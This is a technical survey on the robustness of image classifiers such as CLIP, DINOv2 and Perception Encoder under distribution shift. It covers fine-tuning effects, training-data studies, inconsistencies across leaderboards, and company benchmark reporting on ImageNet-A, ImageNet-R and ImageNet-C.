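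Fine-tuning on ImageNet probably makes CLIP less robust by teaching it to use cues that help only within ImageNet, such as the grass behind a cow. ImageNetV2 keeps most of the accuracy gain because its makers copied ImageNet's collection process. The CLIP team suggested this explanation but did not claim to have confirmed it. The loss of robustness is gradual. A classifier trained on CLIP's features with 16 labelled images per class matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust.

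Retraining the whole network has a similar effect. According to *Interpreting CLIP*, fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers CLIP's robustness, although a significant part remains. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) gives the same warning.

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, WiSE-FT, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). They fine-tune the model as usual and then average its weights, one by one, with the weights it had before:

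$$\theta_e=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the zero-shot weights, $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned weights, and $\alpha$ is a number between zero and one. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original.

To see how this can help, suppose a model adds up evidence from shape and background and answers "cow" if the total is above zero. Before fine-tuning, it gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 0. After fine-tuning, both weights are 1. Averaging the two sets of weights with $\alpha=0.5$ gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 0.5.

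| Picture | Shape evidence | Background evidence | Zero-shot total | Fine-tuned total | Averaged total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden cow on grass | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Cow on a beach | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Each original model misses one cow, but the averaged model finds both. It would still miss the cow on the beach if the background evidence there were −1, so averaging helps only when the mistakes are not too extreme.

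Neural networks are nonlinear, and averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless model. WiSE-FT works because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* reports that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the averaged model was more accurate under distribution shift and about as accurate on ImageNet, so much of the robustness lost in fine-tuning can be recovered without new data.

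Later work builds on the method. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* uses the averaged network as a teacher during a further round of fine-tuning and clearly improves on ordinary fine-tuning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late versions of a language model to combine the early version's varied answers with the late version's accuracy on mathematics problems.

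### Are drawings still a shift for a web-trained model?

Doubts about ImageNet-R predate CLIP. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that pretraining on Instagram pictures cut a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But they noted that Instagram has plenty of art showing ImageNet's kinds of objects, and they had no reason to believe the training set excluded it. Without seeing the pictures, they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for these networks.

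Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, whose collectors had tried to keep drawings out, lowered a ResNet-50's error by only about one point. This fits the idea that the Instagram networks had learned from drawings, but the small gain could also be due to ImageNet-21K having different labels and being about 70 times smaller than the Instagram dataset.

Exact copies of test images in CLIP's training data are a smaller worry than similar images. The CLIP team checked the training data against 35 test sets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any set. But a search for duplicates does not find a different drawing of a lighthouse in the same style as a test image.

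Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed similar images as well as copies. For each test image, they used the vectors of another CLIP model to find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every LAION picture more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining collection was still huge, but it contained nothing closer to the test images than ImageNet does.

| Test set | Test images with a near-duplicate in LAION-400M | LAION pictures removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
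|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 of 50,889 | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 297 of 30,000 | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 5 of 7,500 | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |

The retrained CLIP kept most of its advantage. An equally accurate network trained on ImageNet would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, about 30 points below CLIP. Near-copies evidently account for only a small part of CLIP's score.

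The group acknowledged a gap in the method. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats and lorries. CLIP could learn from those what a sketch looks like, and combine this with what it has learned about dogs from photographs.

A year later, an overlapping team closed the gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A picture counted as natural if it kept fine texture, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to the 200 million pictures, setting the thresholds so that 98% of selections were correct on labelled validation images.

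At least 7.9% of the web pictures, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the collection from which the earlier study had removed similar images.

They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million pictures each. The table gives average accuracy on five natural and seven rendition test sets, after the team had removed renditions from the natural sets and natural images from the rendition sets.

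| Training pictures (57 million) | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. Adding only clear renditions, as in the mixed collection, restored all of the lost accuracy, so the many ambiguous pictures in the random collection are not the main reason it helped.

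The two studies are compatible. CLIP needs to have seen drawings in training, but not ones that closely resemble the test images. Photographs also help somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R is still relevant to someone who wants to classify cartoons, but it may not indicate how well CLIP will handle a kind of picture that is missing from its training data.

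Renditions explain only part of CLIP's advantage. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, models trained only on natural pictures were as robust, relative to their ImageNet accuracy, as models trained on the full mixture. Neither renditions nor near-copies can explain CLIP's advantage on these test sets. The variety of the photographs is the obvious remaining explanation, but these experiments did not test it.

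### Data amount, data variety and model size

Published scores for OpenAI's and LAION's models allow two fairly clean comparisons. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches. ViT-L/14 is the larger model, and its patches are 14 pixels wide instead of 32. In these comparisons it also takes bigger images.

| Model and training data | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketch (%) |
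|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 63.4 | 56.0 | 31.4 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION's 413 million pairs | 62.9 | 55.1 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 49.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 77.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 |

The two ViT-B/32 models have nearly the same design and amount of training data, and they are equally accurate on ImageNet. But OpenAI's model scores ten points higher on ImageNet-A and seven points lower on sketches. The contents of a training set can therefore raise one robustness score and lower another without affecting ImageNet accuracy.

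OpenAI's two models were trained on the same data, but the stronger network is more than twice as accurate on ImageNet-A. Fang and colleagues note that OpenAI had already ruled out model size as a cause of CLIP's robustness, but they mean effective robustness. A larger model moves further along CLIP's trend without rising above it. Size and image detail still matter a great deal for accuracy itself, and the headline 77.1% depends on both the data and the network.

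Adding data has much the same effect as using a larger model. When Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues increased their training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, accuracy rose, but the models trained without renditions stayed at around 0.4 times the accuracy of the others on most rendition sets. They expect the same at larger scales, although 57 million is only about a seventh of the 400 million images used to train CLIP.

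The choice of training pictures can matter more than their number. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues trained CLIP on the 100 million LAION pictures most similar to six test sets. It averaged 50.7% on those sets, about the same as when trained on 400 million pictures. It averaged 43.7% when trained on 100 million pictures chosen by a method that removes redundant ones without using the test sets. Because the first selection relied on the test images, it is useful for research but isn't a fair way to get a good score.

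*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained small CLIP models on narrower or wider ranges of visual styles. With a ResNet as the image encoder, the wider range raised accuracy on sketches from 16.4% to 28.6%. With two transformers, the gains were only 2.5 and 3.6 points. These experiments provide the controlled evidence for variety that Fang and colleagues lacked, though the benefit depends on the network. The gains were also smaller with base datasets that may already have contained some drawings.

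*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares four CLIP models of the same size trained on different web collections. They misclassified between 6.3% and 9.5% of ImageNet-R, and a larger collection helped little without careful selection. The paper infers that handling artistic styles is largely independent of the training data. But the experiment with LAION's renditions suggests that drawings in the training data do matter. All four collections probably contain plenty of them, so the comparison doesn't show how CLIP would perform without them.

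*CLIMP* (2026) argues that a network's design can matter more than the amount of training data. It replaces CLIP's transformer with Mamba, which reads its input in sequence and keeps a running summary. The best version averaged 35.2% over five ImageNet variants, two points above the best transformer baseline. The evidence that design can outweigh data comes from ImageNet-O, where both Mamba versions beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger. But ImageNet-O tests whether a model notices unfamiliar objects, so the result does not show that a better design can replace drawings in the training data.

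## Leaderboards and shared evaluation code

To report a robustness score, a researcher needs the test images, code to run the network on them, and other networks' scores for comparison. All three are now free to download, so reporting results on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-A takes little more than computer time. But each evaluation package sets some parts of the test and leaves others to the user, so the same network can get several different but correct scores.

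### The original files and score table

Hendrycks and Dietterich provide the corrupted images as files, with smaller sets for quick experiments and a spreadsheet for calculating the mCE. Everyone who uses the standard files tests on the same photographs, with the same corruptions, at 224 by 224 pixels. Researchers can use the files to test any kind of network, whatever its training data.

The ImageNet-C project page also has a leaderboard with much stricter rules. It accepts only ResNet-50 networks trained on the standard ImageNet training set and tested on 224×224-pixel images, so it compares training methods and shows little about how the best available classifiers perform. DeepAugment with AugMix has the lowest mean corruption error (mCE), at 53.6. As of March 2025, the project's last update was in August 2022.

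Comparisons can still mislead under these rules. According to a note under the table, Patch Uniform reduced the mCE of its developers' own ResNet-50 by 6.3 points, from 80.6 to 74.3, but that result is only 2.4 points better than the table's ordinary ResNet-50. The second-place network, Assemble-ResNet50, has a clean error of 17.9%, against 23.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50, so some of its advantage probably comes from better accuracy on clean images.

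For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues provide a download page without a score table, which left the ranking to other people.

### Loaders and testing code

A dataset loader is a short program that delivers a test set in a standard format. The ImageNet-C loader from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, generates the corrupted images from the user's own copy of ImageNet instead of downloading the released files. It fixes the randomness so that every run produces the same images, but only users with the same version of the loader are guaranteed identical images. Version 5.0.0 has no release notes in which users could check whether the images changed.

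TensorFlow's ImageNet-A loader leaves more of the evaluation to the user. It supplies the 7,500 photographs at their original sizes, with labels from the full list of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The user has to decide how to resize and crop the photographs, and has to restrict the network's predictions to the 200 classes in ImageNet-A.

Google Research's *Robustness Metrics*, released in 2020 by Josip Djolonga and colleagues, is a library that builds on these loaders. The user writes a short file defining how to run a model, then requests measurements by metric and dataset, such as calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) on ImageNet-A. The library computes each metric the same way for every model and requires the user to specify which variant of ImageNetV2 to use. By default it crops images to 224 pixels, but each model's file can replace that step, and models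 may be trained on any data. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the library, although much of what the library measures is ordinary accuracy on unusual images.

Taori and colleagues released both the code and the model results for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Their testbed contains about a billion predictions from the 204 models, so researchers can compare a new model with these without rerunning them. When a shifted test set has only some of ImageNet's classes, the testbed also measures accuracy on ordinary images using only those classes. It includes models trained on any data but puts those trained on much more data than ImageNet in a separate group.

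The most actively maintained collection is probably PyTorch Image Models, a library of pretrained networks usually called timm. Its result files cover the ordinary ImageNet validation images, a relabelled version, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, but not ImageNet-C. Hugging Face's *Results* page directs readers to these files, and a leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face reads its scores from them. All networks are tested on the same images and class subsets with the same software, but they can differ in training data and in image size, with inputs of 224, 300 or 320 pixels. In October 2025 the developers added a few models and checked the results on several software versions. Their release notes up to November 2026 list many new models but no later update of these files.

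Models like CLIP need a different kind of suite, because someone has to write a text for each class. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and DataComp, a 2023 competition in building training sets, both use a suite of 38 datasets that includes ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The suite fixes the prompts and class names, which can affect CLIP's scores considerably. OpenCLIP lists scores for models trained on any data. DataComp fixes the model, training code and amount of computation at each of four scales, and participants in its main contest change only the training data. Its scores are therefore much better evidence of how training data affects performance than the scores of a list of released models.

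### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) mainly ranks defences against adversarial attacks, but it also has a leaderboard for ImageNet-C. It provides the evaluation code and most of the ranked models, so anyone can rerun those models' scores. The ImageNet-C leaderboard uses the released 224-pixel images and plain average accuracy instead of mCE. Models can use extra training data, which is noted in their records. The project's general rules exclude models that run an optimisation loop during the test, which seems to rule out adaptation methods such as Tent.

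In May 2022 the team fixed a mistake in how the program prepared the images. The program had been enlarging them to 256 pixels and then keeping only the central 224, which cut off almost a quarter of each picture. The correction swapped first and second place.

The leaderboard also seems to use only 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. All 12 models in the published list have a clean accuracy that is a multiple of 0.02 percentage points, which is consistent with a sample of that size, and the project's example commands use 5,000 images too. With 5,000 images, the standard error of a typical clean accuracy is about 0.6 points, so the two ResNet-50 entries with the highest accuracy on corrupted images, at 53.28% and 52.90%, may be in the wrong order.

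The 52.90% on RobustBench and the 53.6 at the top of Hendrycks and Dietterich's table both come from the ImageNet-R paper, but the first is an accuracy and the second is a relative error. They probably also belong to different networks, since the clean accuracy on RobustBench (76.86%) fits DeepAugment alone better than DeepAugment with AugMix, which scored 75.8% in the paper.

### Papers with Code and its copies

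Papers with Code was a public wiki that linked papers to their code and ranked their scores. It closed in July 2025, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. CodeSOTA, a rival site, reports in *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) that Meta retired it, that its address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, and that the old data remains in an archive that is no longer updated. TensorFlow's page for ImageNet-A still links to the old site.

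Volunteers and companies have put copies of the boards back online. Niels, of Hugging Face's open-source team, is building a replacement. AI agents extract scores from papers, and Niels personally checks the results. The table below shows the leading entries on several boards and the dates of their papers.

| Board | Measure | Leading entry | Score | Date of paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, ImageNet-C | mCE | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | June 2020 |
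| RobustBench, ImageNet-C | Average accuracy | DeiT-B | 67.55% | April 2022 |
| Copy of Papers with Code, "domain generalization", ImageNet-C | mCE | DINOv2 | 28.2 | April 2023 |
| Copy of Papers with Code, "domain adaptation", ImageNet-C | mCE | EfficientNet-L2 with self-learning | 22 | April 2021 |
| HyperAI, ImageNet-A | Accuracy | Model soups (BASIC-L) | 94.17% | 2022 |

None of these entries is later than April 2023, so the boards are a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

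Papers with Code fixed only the task, the dataset and the metric, and it listed ImageNet-C under three different tasks: domain generalization, domain adaptation and unsupervised domain adaptation. The domain generalization board ranks DINOv2, a Meta model, first and marks whether each entry used extra training data. The domain adaptation board ranks the same DINOv2 result third, behind two networks that adapted to the test images. Those two networks also lead the unsupervised domain adaptation board. A reader who checks only one board will misjudge either the best result or the conditions under which it was achieved.

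The boards also have gaps, because they depended on people submitting results. Noisy Student's mCE of 28.3 would rank second under "domain generalization", but the second-place entry has 30.8. On ImageNet-A, HyperAI lists scores of 84.53%, 81.5%, 79.5% and 76.7% below the top two, but neither Noisy Student (83.7%) nor CLIP (77.1%) appears among them.

The ImageNet-A leaderboard lists accuracy, while OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet r* lists error, so CLIP's 88.9% accuracy on ImageNet-R would appear there as 11.1. OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet c* has separate columns for mCE and another measure, and many cells are empty. AugMix's 65.3 is in the mCE column and a ConvNeXt network's 64.3 is in the other, so the two scores cannot be ranked against each other.

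### Six correct numbers for one network

The Noisy Student results show how easily errors can get into such tables. Xie and colleagues tested the same network on both released versions of ImageNet-C, resizing the images to suit the network, and reported two measures for each. The last column below is 100% minus the accuracy.

| Released images | mCE | Average accuracy (%) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
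| 224 pixels | 30.0 | 76.5 | 23.5 |
| 299 pixels | 28.3 | 77.8 | 22.2 |

A column headed "ImageNet-C" could contain any of these six numbers. Someone compiling a table from abstracts would print 28.3. A careful comparison with Facebook's network, which Orhan tested at 224 pixels, would use 30.0. In RobustBench's format, the figure would be 76.5%. The network would not qualify for Hendrycks and Dietterich's table because it isn't a ResNet-50.

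If DINOv2's score of 28.2 comes from the 224-pixel images, the comparable score for Noisy Student is 30.0 rather than 28.3, and DINOv2 is 1.8 points ahead instead of nearly tied. Noisy Student's average error of 22.2% is even easier to misread because it is close to the adapted EfficientNet-L2's record mCE of 22, while Noisy Student's own mCE is 28.3 or 30.0.

Average error and mCE can be roughly converted into each other. AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C is 78.9%, so

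$$\text{mCE}\approx 100\times\frac{\text{average error}}{78.9}$$

For Noisy Student at 224 pixels, this gives $100\times 23.5/78.9\approx 29.8$, close to the published 30.0. The two differ slightly because the mCE divides by AlexNet's error on each corruption before averaging. By the same formula, RobustBench's top accuracy of 67.55% corresponds to an mCE of about 41, much worse than DINOv2's.

At 299 pixels, the formula gives 28.1, again close to the published value. Xie and colleagues therefore seem to have used the same AlexNet errors for both image sizes. If so, dividing by those errors did not correct for larger images being easier to classify, and no conversion formula can correct for it afterwards.

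### Effects on research

Shared results make mistakes easier to catch. In 2019, Orhan's mistaken ImageNet-A score for Facebook's largest network went uncorrected for four months, during which Google used it as a baseline. Facebook's Instagram networks are now in timm, so anyone who doubts such a score can look it up or rerun the test. Starting a project is also easier. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit that combines robustness tests with training methods, includes a pretrained model with an mCE of 31.4.

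Shared code can also give everyone the same mistake, as RobustBench's cropping did, but a public mistake needs only one person to notice it.

A more lasting problem is that researchers tune their methods to a test they know. According to the notes that OpenI reproduces, ImageNet's validation set is "not a true test set", because developers use it to choose between versions of a model. ImageNet-C consists of the same 50,000 photographs, so this applies to it too. Tuning to the photographs probably does little harm, since Recht and colleagues found hardly any sign of such tuning when they collected new ones. Tuning to the 15 corruptions looks more serious, because AugMix and DeepAugment lost nearly half their gains on corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C.

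In May 2022, Croce and colleagues added 12 corruptions that account for a scene's three-dimensional layout, partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C. They still sort the leaderboard by ImageNet-C accuracy, so a researcher who wants first place still has the same reason to work on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

Tables also lead people to average different shifts into a single "robustness" column. DataComp, for example, publishes an average over six ImageNet variants. Such an average can hide large differences between models. The two ViT-B/32 models from the previous section have nearly the same average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, at 49.7% for OpenAI's and 49.9% for LAION's. But OpenAI's is ten points better on ImageNet-A, while LAION's is seven points better on ImageNet-Sketch and so is the better choice for sorting drawings.

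An equal-weighted average also gives the most influence to the test on which models differ most, often ImageNet-A. OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 on five shifted test sets, and CLIP led by an average of 41 points. ImageNet-A contributes about 15 of those points and ImageNetV2 only about one.

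## What Google, Meta and OpenAI papers reported, 2021 to 2026

The top entries on the public leaderboards date from 2023 or earlier, but companies still report ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R scores when they publish new image models. Meta did so as recently as August 2026. Companies report ImageNet-C scores less often, and several Google papers omit all three benchmarks from their main results.

### Abstract, appendix and main text

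In 2020, Google reported Noisy Student's ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C scores in the paper's abstract. Meta reported scores for two later major image models in appendices. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) presents MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, and *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents ConvNeXt, a modernised ResNet. Both papers report results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R under the heading "Robustness evaluation". *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022), which presents another pretraining method, also reports results on all three in an appendix.

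By 2023, papers were again reporting the scores in their main text. Google's *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), on the ViT-22B model, reports ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R scores in its main classification tables and ImageNet-C scores in a separate part on reliability. Meta's *DINOv2* (2023) reports all three in a table titled "Domain Generalization".

In 2025 a robustness score appeared in an abstract again, when *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported an "average zero-shot ImageNet robustness" of 86.6 for Meta's model of the same name. Later that year, Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) listed ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C under the heading "Hard". *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, listed ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R under "General Image Classification", beside ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Meta had called the same tests robustness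 evaluation in 2021.

Google's other papers used different test sets. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduces SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, and lists zero-shot results on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a relabelled version of the ImageNet validation set. *SigLIP 2* (2025) uses the same sets in its main zero-shot table. *TIPSv2* (2026) covers nine kinds of task but uses only ordinary ImageNet for classifying images into ImageNet's classes.

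In the table below, "linear probe" means that the researchers trained a new final layer on ImageNet's labels and left the rest of the network unchanged. A dash means that the paper's main results for that model don't include the test set.

| Date | Company | Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Type of test | Column names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI | CLIP | – | 77.1 | 88.9 | Zero-shot | ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R |
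| Nov 2021 | Meta | MAE (ViT-H) | mCE 33.8 | 68.2 | 64.4 | Fine-tuned | IN-Corruption, IN-Adversarial, IN-Rendition |
| Jan 2022 | Meta | ConvNeXt-XL | mCE 38.8 | 69.3 | 68.2 | Fine-tuned | C, A, R |
| Feb 2023 | Google | ViT-22B | 83.7% accuracy | 90.1 | 96.0 | Fine-tuned for C, zero-shot for A and R | IN-C, IN-A, IN-R |
| Mar 2023 | Google | SigLIP | – | – | – | Zero-shot | – |
| Apr 2023 | Meta | DINOv2 | 24.1 | 81.7 | 81.1 | Linear probe | Im-C, Im-A, Im-R |
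| Feb 2025 | Google | SigLIP 2 | – | – | – | Zero-shot | – |
| Apr 2025 | Meta | Perception Encoder | – | 92.6 | 96.5 | Zero-shot | ImageNet Adversarial, ImageNet Renditions |
| Aug 2025 | Meta | DINOv3 | 19.6 | 86.9 | 91.1 | Linear probe | C, A, R |
| Apr 2026 | Google | TIPSv2 | – | – | – | Zero-shot and linear probe | – |
| Aug 2026 | Meta | MoE-ViE-H | – | 93.2 | 96.2 | Zero-shot | ImageNet Adversarial, ImageNet Renditions |

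The DINOv2 scores come from Meta's 2025 retest, which used larger images than the original paper did. The ImageNet-C figures for DINOv2 and DINOv3 are error scores, presumably mCE as in Meta's earlier papers.

OpenAI has only one row in the table, which shows that the company used ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R in 2021 but not whether it kept using them. The table has evidence of repeated use by Google and Meta over several years, though Google's is less consistent.

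*IronViT* (2026), by Huang, Hu and colleagues at the carmaker Xpeng, includes ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R among its zero-shot tests, but not ImageNet-C. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) tests classification only on the ordinary ImageNet validation images.

### ImageNet-C and zero-shot models

The zero-shot results above never included ImageNet-C. Google tested ViT-22B on it after fine-tuning the model on ImageNet, and Meta tested DINOv2 and DINOv3 on it with a linear probe.

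The simplest explanation is that later papers copied OpenAI's choice of tests. Bolya and colleagues compute their robustness average from six sets: ImageNet's validation images, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. These are exactly the six sets on which OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 four years earlier. (The validation images aren't much of a distribution shift, but leaving them out would only change the average from 86.6 to 86.8.)

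Computing time may also be a factor, since ImageNet-C has 500 times as many images as ImageNet-A. ImageNet-C's metric, mean corruption error (mCE), is awkward to average with accuracies.

Leaving it out loses information. The comparison in *DINOv3* includes five strong encoders (networks that turn pictures into features for other programs to use), all tested with a linear probe:

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error score |
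|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 19.6 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 87.9 | 81.6 | 85.2 | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 24.1 |

Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet and tie on ImageNet-R, but SigLIP 2 does much worse on corrupted images. EVA-CLIP matches DINOv2 on ImageNet-A and beats it on ImageNet-R, yet its ImageNet-C score is nine points worse. Someone choosing an encoder for a camera that works in bad weather would want the ImageNet-C score, which a typical zero-shot table omits. The five encoders differ in size, data and training method, so the comparison does not explain why some handle corruption better.

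Meta has also tested models on ImageNet-C-bar, a newer set of corruptions. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, ConvNeXt-B and RVT-B, a transformer designed for robustness, tie on ImageNet-C with an mCE of 46.8. But RVT-B has the lower error on ImageNet-C-bar, at 30.8% compared with 34.4% for ConvNeXt-B.

### Type of test and image size

Rows of the adoption table that use different types of test are not comparable. For example, MAE's ViT-H network scored 68.2% on ImageNet-A after fine-tuning on ImageNet, but 10.2% when the DINOv2 team tested it with a linear probe. Its ImageNet-R accuracy was 64.4% after fine-tuning and 34.4% with the linear probe, and its mCE was 33.8 and 61.4, respectively.

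Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Fine-tuning can change everything the network has learned, while a linear probe only measures how well a simple classifier can use the existing features. MAE's features evidently need substantial changes. A reader who saw only the linear-probe score of 10.2% would conclude that MAE had failed on ImageNet-A, although Meta's original paper reported that fine-tuned MAE had nearly doubled the previous best score of 35.8%.

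Image size also affects scores, but not always in the same direction. Enlarging the fine-tuned MAE network's input to 448 pixels raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 68.2% to 76.7% but worsened its ImageNet-C mCE from 33.8 to 36.8. DINOv2's mCE improved from 28.2 in the original test at 224 pixels to 24.1 in the retest at 448.

### How close current models are to the ceiling

The table below shows zero-shot accuracy over time. The scores for Google's ALIGN, BASIC and CoCa, which all learned to match images with text, come from the comparison in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. To test ViT-22B zero-shot, Google froze the trained image network and trained a text encoder to match it, a method called locked-image tuning (LiT).

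| Model | Year | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 2021 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 88.9 |
| ALIGN (Google) | 2021 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 92.2 |
| BASIC (Google) | 2021 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 95.7 |
| CoCa (Google) | 2022 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 |
| ViT-22B with LiT (Google) | 2023 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 96.0 |
| SigLIP 2 (Google) | 2025 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 |
| Perception Encoder (Meta) | 2025 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 |
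| MoE-ViE-H (Meta) | 2026 | 85.1 | 93.2 | 96.2 |

Nearly all the progress came between CLIP and CoCa. Over the next four years, the best ImageNet-A score in the table rose by three points, and the best ImageNet-R score hardly changed.

On ImageNet-A, all models from CoCa onwards score slightly above the estimated human accuracy of about 90%. MoE-ViE-H misclassifies about 510 of the 7,500 photographs, an accuracy of about 93.2%. The top score on HyperAI's leaderboard, 94.17% from 2022, is still higher. On ImageNet-R, a score of 96.6% means about 1,000 errors in 30,000 pictures. Some of the remaining errors may be due to incorrect labels, so the highest achievable score could be below 100%.

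Differences between the best models are now very small. Zhang and colleagues report that MoE-ViE-H, with far fewer active parameters, beats the largest Perception Encoder by 0.6 points on ImageNet-A, or 45 of its 7,500 images. The standard error of a score near 93% on that many images is about 0.3 points, so the difference is weak evidence that one model is better at this kind of image.

ImageNet-C also leaves little room for improvement, although the best score looks further from zero. If DINOv3's 19.6 is an mCE, its average error on corrupted images is about 15.5%. Its error on clean images is 11.6%, so corruption adds only about four percentage points, compared with 37 for the original ResNet-50. ViT-22B's 83.7% accuracy corresponds to an mCE of about 21, so Google had nearly reached that level two and a half years earlier.

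ImageNet-A is still a useful test for small models because it separates encoders that score similarly on ImageNet. Four encoders with about 0.1 billion active parameters score between 76.2% and 79.3% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A, SigLIP scores 45.1%, SigLIP 2 scores 55.0%, Perception Encoder scores 62.4% and MoE-ViE scores 68.0%. Small encoders matter because phones and robots often cannot run large ones.

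### Why companies use these tests

None of the papers fully explains its choice of tests, but the tests have clear advantages. The images are free, and researchers can use them on a finished ImageNet classifier without retraining it. The MAE and ConvNeXt teams both stress that they tested their models without specialised fine-tuning.

The three sets also use only ImageNet classes, so a network trained on ImageNet already has a label for every image in them, whereas Google had to match the labels in its JFT collection to ImageNet's before it could test models trained only on JFT.

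*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that networks trained on ImageNet's labels beat CLIP models on most robustness sets, but not on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. The paper suggests that the supervised networks benefited from being fine-tuned on the classes these sets share with ImageNet, and it calls for robustness tests that are not tied to ImageNet. Robots and cars have to recognise many things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

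Another attraction is that larger models show large gains. Google tested vision transformers of increasing size with a linear probe at 224 pixels:

| Transformer | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 80.2 | 31.2 | 75.0 |
| L/16 | 86.7 | 68.0 | 89.9 |
| g/14 | 88.5 | 77.5 | 92.3 |
| ViT-22B | 89.5 | 83.8 | 94.3 |

Going from g/14 to the 22-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by one point on ImageNet and by more than six on ImageNet-A. The larger gain gives companies that pay for such models a reason to report ImageNet-A results. Some of the difference comes from how ImageNet-A was filtered, but the improvement was also larger in proportional terms, with error falling by 28% on ImageNet-A and 9% on ImageNet.

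Google also plotted its models using Taori and colleagues' method. As the models grew, their accuracy under the shift rose in line with their ImageNet accuracy. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised both accuracies but reduced effective robustness, as it had for CLIP. Google's analysis therefore supports a more modest claim than the steep rise on ImageNet-A might suggest.

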